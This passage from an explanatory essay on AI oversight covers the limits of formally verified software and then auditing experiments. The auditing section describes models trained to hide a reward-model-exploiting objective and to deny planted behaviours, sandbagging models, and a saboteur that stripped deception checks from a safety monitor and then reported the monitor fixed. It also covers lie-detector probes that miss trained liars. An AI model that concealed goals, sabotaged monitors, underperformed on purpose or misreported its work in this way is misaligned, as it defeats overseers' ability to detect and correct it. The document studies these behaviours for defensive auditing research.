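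The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), describes the vehicles' security as unprecedented against many important kinds of attack. It also lists weaknesses that remained. One aircraft left its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside, because the specification did not match what people wanted. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the model of how quickly it slowed down was poor.

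A small error of this kind can have serious consequences. In the braking example from the previous section, the car stops within 25 metres from a speed of 20 metres per second if its brakes decelerate it at 8 metres per second squared. If the real brakes achieve only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres and hits an obstacle 30 metres away, even though the proof contains no mistake.

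Some users also misunderstood the tools and thought the guarantees were stronger than they were. This is especially worrying for oversight because people may watch a system less carefully once they hear it is verified.

The programme also excluded physical attacks and much of communications security, and it assumed that the hardware was correct. Within those limits, its results support the valuable conclusion that proofs can stop whole classes of remote attack and can keep a compromised component from taking over the rest of a vehicle.

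### Where bugs remain in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes. All three are distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in or around the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other resources.
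- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in specifications.

The researchers found no bugs in the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they searched for them specifically. These rules are notoriously difficult to program, and mature unverified systems have many bugs there. The study covered only three verified systems, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

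Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment in which the software ran. The Chapar system was verified on the assumption that the network would deliver every message exactly once, but it sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A single lost message could leave users with old data indefinitely. In another system, Verdi, a server could run out of working memory and crash if another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. This crash could happen in code generated from the verified part because the proof did not cover memory use.

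Two of the tool bugs could make a verifier accept incorrect programs. One of the specification bugs was more subtle. It involved IronFleet, a system with code to stop it from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification didn't cover repeated requests, and that users could handle these themselves. A bank using such a system to pay out loans would want to know that a program could pass verification and still pay a customer twice.

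Overseers can use the same method by deliberately breaking a program and checking whether its proof fails, which requires much less expertise than reading the proof. If someone deletes line 3 of the lending program, which refuses applicants above the 40% limit, the proof about that limit fails. But the proof still succeeds if someone deletes line 4, which sends people in new jobs to a loan officer. The bank then knows that its specification doesn't cover new jobs, and can decide whether it should.

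Formally verified software still needs testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* states that formal methods "eliminate the need for debugging", but the seL4 project still tests its kernel, partly to check code that the proofs assume to be correct.

### When the software works and the system fails

Even a perfect proof about software removes only the risks that come from software. The proofs for the Perseverance Mars lander ruled out failures caused by faults in its software, but did not show that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If those figures applied to a new mission, perfect software would reduce its chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

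The Boeing 737 MAX is a worse example, although it did not involve formal proofs. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

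In 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators published their final report on the first crash. Among the contributing factors, they listed the decision to rely on a single sensor and incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond. They also found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for the crew to respond properly. MCAS had largely done what its designers intended. A correct proof that it lowered the nose whenever the sensor reported too steep an angle would not have saved anyone. The pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS used, but they did not know enough about the system to recognise in time what was happening.

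### Whether people can follow explicit rules

Symbolic systems become harder for people to read as they grow, which weakens readability as an argument for them. Even for seL4, a small kernel in which every line is explicit, Klein and colleagues report that the security proof revealed many ways information could pass between programs. Some of these surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years.

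The same thing happened with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. It still worked well, but it had become so difficult to change that the company was rewriting it in a more structured language. Someone can check how each of the six lending rules affects every other because they form only 15 pairs, whereas 6,200 rules form about 19 million.

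Cynthia Rudin, who recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions, wants them to be small enough to avoid this problem. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that was always right could replace the black box. One of her examples is a learned list of three short rules that uses age, sex and past offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use.

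A readable model doesn't necessarily lead to better oversight. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded these participants.

This objection weakens Rudin's argument but doesn't refute it. Someone with time to study a short set of rules can find a bad one and change it before the bank uses the rules. But showing the same rules to a busy loan officer may not help the officer catch a bad decision.

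### AI and the falling cost of proof

Until recently, the labour needed for proofs limited verification to small and unusually important programs. AI models can now do much of this work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary English did not help significantly. *A benchmark for vericoding* also reports that success on a related task, verification in Dafny alone, rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

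The problems differed between the three languages, so these results do not show how much harder one language is than another. *AlgoVeri* fixes this by using the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, about half the success rate in the earlier benchmark, so results depend on the choice of problems. Much stronger models have appeared since, so both sets of figures probably understate what AI can do now.

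If a model fails to prove its program correct, the checker rejects the program and the model can try again, so a low success rate mainly means more time and computing. A program that passes because its specification was weak is a greater concern for an overseer. Suppose a bank wants software that sorts applications by date, but specifies only that the resulting list must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The bank also needs to specify that the list contains every application exactly once.

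Success rates on these benchmarks count programs that meet a given specification, so they don't measure how often specifications for real projects are wrong. AI models can also write specifications, but these may be weaker than they look. For example, a model asked to verify an addition program might prove only that the program gives the right answer in two cases.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann expects this to become the main problem. As AI takes over the proofs, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. It is also developing ways to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions so that they can audit what the AI is proving.

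### Whether verified software can compete

The record supports Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that explicit code will match machine learning where learning is strongest. People already knew how to write kernels, compilers and file systems and could specify them, and the proofs made these programs more reliable. None of these projects replaced a learned system. The HACMS researchers chose a camera application as an example of software that they would have to leave unverified, and computer vision is one of the areas where learning has been most successful.

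The record suggests that verified software can be fast and affordable enough to be useful. Most of the programs in the table above lose less than a quarter of their speed, and AI is making proofs cheaper. A bank could replace an opaque neural network that makes lending decisions with short, verified rules and probably lose little accuracy, though it could not currently do the same with a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

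Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will use AI only as a tool for writing verified software. As soon as such a tool exists, someone can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action to take next, carries out the answer and repeats. Proofs about the programs it wrote would remain valid, but they would not cover the agent's choices.

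## Experiments in which auditors search for planted behaviours

Researchers test audits by training a flaw into a model, hiding it from the auditors, and scoring what the auditors find. Without such experiments, an audit that reports no problems is hard to interpret.

In what researchers call an auditing game, one team trains a behaviour into a model, and a second team investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. The first team can grade the second team's answer because it knows what it planted. A bank could test its own auditors this way by training a copy of its lending network to reject every applicant from one postcode.

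### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The researchers wanted a model whose many odd behaviours came from a single objective, because auditors who notice the behaviours may still miss the objective.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers in imitation of human judges. Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make. For example, a reward model might give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, or give answers lower scores if they advise the user to see a doctor. The training then had three parts:

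1. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on made-up research abstracts, company memos and chat logs that presented the 52 mistakes as real. Some of these documents cited a fictional Oxford study.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes, first with example answers and then with rewards.
3. They trained it to conceal this. One of the invented mistakes was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in the training process. The researchers also had the model practise against questions designed to expose its aim.

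The finished model also exploited the five mistakes left out of the second part, as well as new ones described only in a news article in the prompt. A model that had only learned 47 habits would not do this. Versions that never saw the made-up documents exploited these mistakes much less. The researchers say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing something across many settings, including new ones. They therefore concluded that this model had the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

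### Why three teams succeeded and one failed

Four teams investigated the model. They had about a day to look for anything concerning, then up to two days to explain its odd tendency to end poems with a verse about the poem itself. A correct report had to trace this tendency to mistakes by reward models and list more than 90% of those mistakes.

Some teams could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features that people try to label. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the invented mistakes.

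| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found a feature linked to the mistakes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Catalogued odd behaviours, then found a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Got the model to reveal keywords, then searched the data | 6 | 10 |
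| 4 | Conversation only | None | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The first three teams succeeded by finding the made-up documents, which were only about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences (0.01%) in the main training dataset. Once a team had found a few, it could get the full list of mistakes by searching for more documents or by asking the model.

One researcher in New York solved the problem before most colleagues in California were awake. The organisers then split the original team in two, with the researcher alone as Team 1, so that the others could keep working. The researcher had given the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase from the game's instructions, and inspected the features that became active, finding the revealing one after almost 200 others.

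Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team made the answer look like private notes about what the model should avoid mentioning. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents by chance, because the AI that had written them kept reusing the fictional name "Carlos Mendoza".

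Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could have succeeded in principle, because the model describes all 52 mistakes when someone asks directly about the Oxford study. The team noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but could not rule out that somebody had trained in each odd habit separately. The training data would have helped the team rule this out, because much of it looked like ordinary conversation and did not demonstrate all the habits.

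Team 3 had access to the model's weights but never used them, so access to the training data seems to have mattered more. This conclusion rests on four teams that differed in size and background. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a plain-language account of the experiment, advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

Outside auditors often have no more access than Team 4 had. For example, a bank that rents a chatbot from an AI developer can question the chatbot as much as it likes, but it usually can't search its training data.

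### Which techniques worked

After the game, Marks and colleagues tried eight auditing techniques themselves, already knowing the answer. Prefilling worked well even though the concealment training had included it. For one prefilled prompt, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, and 16% described specific habits.

Another technique has the model write as something other than the assistant. Developers train a chatbot to keep secrets when it speaks as the assistant, but the same model can continue an ordinary text about an assistant. The researchers supplied the start of such a text, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed crucial information. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed such information in 1.2% of conversations. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity helped very little, as fewer than 1% of answers revealed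 anything.

The success of the sparse autoencoders is hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues at first thought that Team 1 had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. But when they entered Team 1's sentence into a simple search tool that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, one of the made-up documents came up in 20th place. This tool doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's feature may only have matched texts about misbehaving AI.

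The autoencoders did better when the researchers started from the odd behaviour. If an auditor searches the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe, the search returns other recipes. But while the model is writing such a recipe, features connected with reward models' mistakes are active. This is some evidence that white-box inspection can link a behaviour to its cause where a text search fails. Marks and colleagues say they would need more blind experiments to know whether such inspection helps in realistic audits.

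### The same game on an open model

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. It also exploited mistakes that its training had not rewarded, but it was much less likely than the original to reveal its objective. An automated attacker almost never got it to do so, even with prefilling or when the attacker already knew the objective. Having the model continue a text about an assistant or write the user's messages also failed almost completely. The success of black-box methods in the first experiment may therefore have depended on weak concealment training.

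One feature from a sparse autoencoder looked more promising. It was active when the model exploited several different mistakes and when it read the made-up documents. In the original Llama model, however, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers did not run a game with blind auditors, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's importance among the others that were active.

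Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) returned to the original game with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The paper reports that auditors with this tool but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is an improvement for auditors in Team 4's position if they are given access to the model's internals, but a single audit would still usually fail. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 13%, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%. However, around 17 of the 20 answers would be wrong, and the overseer would need some way to recognise the right ones.

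### AuditBench

Human teams are slow, and people who have learned which behaviour was planted cannot audit the same model again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes investigator agents, AI models that carry out audits with a given set of tools. One of them played the auditing game from Marks and colleagues, but results from one flawed model may not hold for others.

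In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, training each of 14 behaviours into four models. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The four versions of each behaviour differ in their training. Two were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two were trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained all four not to confess to the behaviour. They trained one version in each pair only on examples of good concealment. For the other, they also penalised confessions, and this worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this step, models trained on documents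 confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. With penalties, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs for each of the 56 models, or 896 in total. The table shows some of the success rates.

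| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with scaffolding | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with scaffolding | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with scaffolding | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None (chat alone) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

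In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In scaffolding, a helper AI writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. Petri is an automated tool that tests a model in many simulated situations and scores its behaviour. Honesty steering shifts the model's internal activity in a direction researchers have associated with honest answers.

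The 58.0% success rate overstates how useful the agent would be to an overseer, who would receive ten guesses and have to work out which one was right. The experiment also does not measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in AuditBench has one.

### When white-box tools helped

Results differed greatly between models, which the averages in the table do not show. The models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training were the easiest to audit. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and also had the weaker concealment training, and they lowered success by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

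Scaffolded text completion also did best on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. One plausible reason is that these models had learned about their behaviour by continuing documents, which is also what they do in text completion. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

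Individual cases show why auditors may still want several tools. On one model with a planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders revealed features related to regulation, which led the agent to ask about it. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded prefilling.

No white-box tool helped with the models that praised only Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With scaffolding, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

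White-box tools had no advantage in *AuditBench*, even though the researchers had trained the models to resist black-box questioning and had done nothing specific against white-box tools. A commenter on the forum LessWrong found this very surprising and counted it as evidence against using white-box tools for auditing. Another agreed about current tools but argued that much better ones may exist, since researchers have explored few of the possibilities. I think both points are fair. For an overseer who must choose a method today, the results favour scaffolded black-box tools, with white-box tools as a supplement.

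Later work has made some progress with model diffing, which compares a flawed model with a reference model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports substantial improvements on AuditBench models trained on documents, but its main method performs about as well as the baseline on models trained on conversations.

Auditors may also fail to find a planted behaviour because the model doesn't reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be partly right.

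### Why a useful tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without an agent, by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often made poor use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helped because the agent no longer had to think of many good prompts itself.

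Tools could also distract the agent. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent time investigating these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own. They detected models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, their successes fell from 60 to 37.

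Even when the agent had good evidence, it sometimes failed to interpret it correctly. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing the expected answers into the code. Sparse autoencoders revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

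An overseer buying an auditing tool should ask how well auditors do with it. Showing that the answer appears somewhere in the tool's output proves much less, because an auditor may still fail to use it. People can have this problem too, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found with readable models.

Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so agents built on those models may use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

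### The saboteur audit

Unlike AuditBench, an experiment at Anthropic in January 2026 included a human auditor, and it shows what a person can add to an automated audit. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build new ones, for example by writing research code and generating training data. A model that sabotaged this work could make its successor less safe. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lighter version of the company's usual audit would detect such a model.

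Researchers prepared five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them saboteurs. To make a saboteur, they instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its answers, removed the instructions and trained another model on the results. One saboteur learned from examples of flagrant sabotage. The other two learned from subtler examples, although they too sometimes sabotaged work openly. None was trained to evade an audit.

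Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, judging the saboteurs more than 97% likely to be trying to sabotage the company and the others less than 50% likely.

Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so the score alone is only moderate evidence. The transcripts are more convincing. In one, a user asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model changed the code so that the monitor no longer looked for signs of deception or self-preservation, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

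The automated part of the audit flagged only the flagrant saboteur. Petri nearly always detected sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall summaries left out the clearest examples for the other two saboteurs, whose average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models.

For example, suppose Petri scores 400 transcripts of one model on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average is 3. If five transcripts now show open sabotage and score 10 instead of 3, the average rises by 5 × 7/400, or about 0.09, which is too little for anyone to notice. But a person who sorts the transcripts by score and reads the top ten will find all five, unless many ordinary transcripts also score 10. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading high-scoring transcripts.

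The averages were especially unhelpful because even the benign models behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. If the benign models had behaved as well as production Sonnet 4.5, average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs. Averages can therefore still be useful, but the automated auditor's failure shows that a summary can leave out evidence the auditor has already found.

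The human auditor mostly chose which transcripts to read and judged what they meant. This took only two hours because Petri had done the searching. The task required expertise, and the experiment had only one auditor, so it doesn't show how well other people would do.

### Saboteurs that hide

Reading individual transcripts works when a single transcript is enough to reveal the behaviour. It works much less well for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, because each bad answer looks like an ordinary mistake. To detect sandbagging, auditors may need to compare average performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues say their automated agents do not yet do well.

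*Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025) shows how hard detecting sandbagging can be. Auditors received five models, two sandbagging and three benign. They classified only one correctly using black-box methods and probes for deception, and two after they were allowed to train the models further.

Anthropic's saboteur models were much easier to catch because they made no attempt to hide. They also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. A model that could recognise an audit might behave well during it and sabotage only real work. The experiment supports Anthropic's claim that its audit would catch a model that sabotages openly, but gives little reason to expect the audit to catch a careful one.

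The automated auditor's failure probably generalises better than the human's success. If a summary omits open sabotage, there is little reason to expect it to mention sabotage that a model conceals.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Success rates in these experiments measure how often auditors find flaws that researchers planted. They would be good estimates for real audits only if planted flaws resembled the hidden flaws that arise on their own during training, and nobody has a representative sample of those hidden flaws for comparison.

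Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, training documents stated the model's secret outright, whereas the cause of a natural flaw may be spread over millions of texts that never mention it. Planted flaws may also be unusually hard to find, because researchers often train models to conceal them, while a model may not conceal a natural flaw at all.

The method used to plant a behaviour can by itself make a large difference. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained harmless quirks into small models with about one billion weights. The quirks included treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and repeatedly mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed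 it about equally often.

The researchers then applied four white-box tools. One of these, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On average, it led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for models that had learned their quirk directly. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, and 16.3% when a fresh model learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it.

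Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But no training method always produced the models that were hardest to audit, and the rankings changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. The best results also generally required comparing the flawed model with its original, clean version, which auditors of a frontier model often don't have.

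The quirks were harmless and the models tiny, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger systems. Other work supports the broader concern that results from models with planted quirks may not generalise. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that measures of a flawed model's realism correlate with audit results, but does not show that realism causes the difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

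Researchers have also found that models primed to mislead auditing tools can lead those tools to confident wrong answers.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, including models that learned their flaw by imitation. An overseer can ask for the same range of tests. If an auditor claims to find 80% of planted flaws, the overseer should ask how the researchers planted them, whether the models had learned to hide them, and how often the auditor accused a model that had none.

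## Experiments on the reliability of interpretability tools

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described how Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected people to use interpretability. According to Hubinger, Olah's main hope was that developers would audit a finished model before deployment to see what it had actually learned. If they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and try again.

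Olah's team measured its progress with an early auditing game. One researcher altered an image-recognition network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

Olah believed that people could eventually translate a whole network into code they could understand, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with verified code would need something like this translation to succeed. In Hubinger's account, the audit depends on the model not trying to deceive the tools.

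### How each tool turns numbers into a claim

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. Interpretability tools take these lists as input.

A probe is the simplest tool. Researchers collect examples with known answers, such as honest and dishonest replies, and record the activation for each. They then fit one weight per number, so that the score

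w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

is high for one group and low for the other. A score above some threshold counts as a detection. This supports the claim that the activation contains information that separates the two groups, but not that the model uses it. A bank might find that a probe can read an applicant's sex from its lending network, even though no later layer takes any notice. To check, the bank can shift the activation along the direction the weights define and see whether the decisions change. If they do, the network probably uses the information, although the shift may have altered something else too.

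Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. They rest on the hypothesis that a network gives each concept its own direction and adds up the directions of the concepts present. This lets it represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. The autoencoder tries to undo the addition by approximating each activation x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where the d's are learned directions, called features, and the z's are strengths that are mostly zero. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the sum of the strengths.

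Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The strengths add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, and training penalises this sum, so it favours the single feature. If the network had combined the first two concepts, this description would still rebuild the activation exactly but would misidentify the concepts the network used.

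People or AI models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They can test a label by changing the feature's strength. When researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one Claude model, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the steps that connect features. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". To check this, a researcher could replace "Texas" with "California" inside the model and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". That result would support the explanation of that one answer. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits,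 but researchers had found only a few by hand when he wrote.

The newest tools are language models that describe another model's activations. An activation oracle receives activations and a question about them, and answers in ordinary language. Researchers train it on questions with known answers, among other tasks. Natural language autoencoders do not need known answers because they use two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of an activation, the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match.

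A close match shows that the description carries useful information, but not that every sentence in it is true. One description Anthropic published suggests that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before writing the line. To test this, a researcher could change that word in the description, rebuild the activation from the edited description, put it back into the model and see whether the rhyme changes.

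### Lie detectors and models that really lie

To measure how well a lie detector works, researchers need models that they know are lying. Such models are hard to obtain, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. It examines seven families of models with planted behaviours and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

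Cooney and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 new models that mention their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. One model believed that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Another model deliberately did badly on maths questions asked in English.

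For comparison, the researchers also instructed 31 ordinary models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. The table shows median results for three detectors on the trained liars and on instructed lies from the ordinary models that the trained liars were built from. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5.

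| Detector | What it uses | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model gives its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so the Apollo probe was almost useless on the trained liars at its chosen threshold. Given one lie and one honest answer, it would still score the lie higher about 75% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.75). Part of the problem is therefore the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations.

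The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary model the instructions behind the gender secret, without training it, the Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so training the behaviour into the model probably caused the probe's decline. The other two detectors did badly even on the instructed version, so they may be unable to detect this kind of lie.

An AI judge scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie when it read their reasoning as well as their answers. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. A model whose reasoning did not reveal its belief would be harder to catch.

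When models were instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones. Nobody knows whether this also holds for models trained to lie, and none of the models tested had been trained to evade the detectors. The 13 models trained to lie were also built from only two closely related models.

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the earlier evidence for the Apollo probe. The paper that introduced the probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, but a bug in the code that set the threshold had inflated the share of lies caught. The corrected figure was 73.2%.

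Even that rate would give an overseer many false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers are lies. The probe would catch about 73 of them but also flag about 999 honest answers, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. An overseer could use the probe to choose about 1,070 answers for closer review, but shouldn't conclude from an alarm alone that the chatbot had lied.

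### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe can transfer perfectly to new subjects without having learned to recognise deception. *Rift* (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained only on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two subjects. But the lies shared a common template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A stricter test would use a different form of lie as well as a different subject.

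No single signal seems to be common to all deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the best universal probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception threaten them and use matching probes. This is sensible for a bank worried about a chatbot inventing loan terms, but less helpful against kinds of deception that nobody has thought of.

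Better ways of building probes may help them generalize. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better between datasets when they use only the main directions in which a model's activations vary as it takes on different roles.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

If a few of a sparse autoencoder's features represent the concepts that matter, a detector that uses only those features should, in principle, be less affected by superficial patterns. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters.

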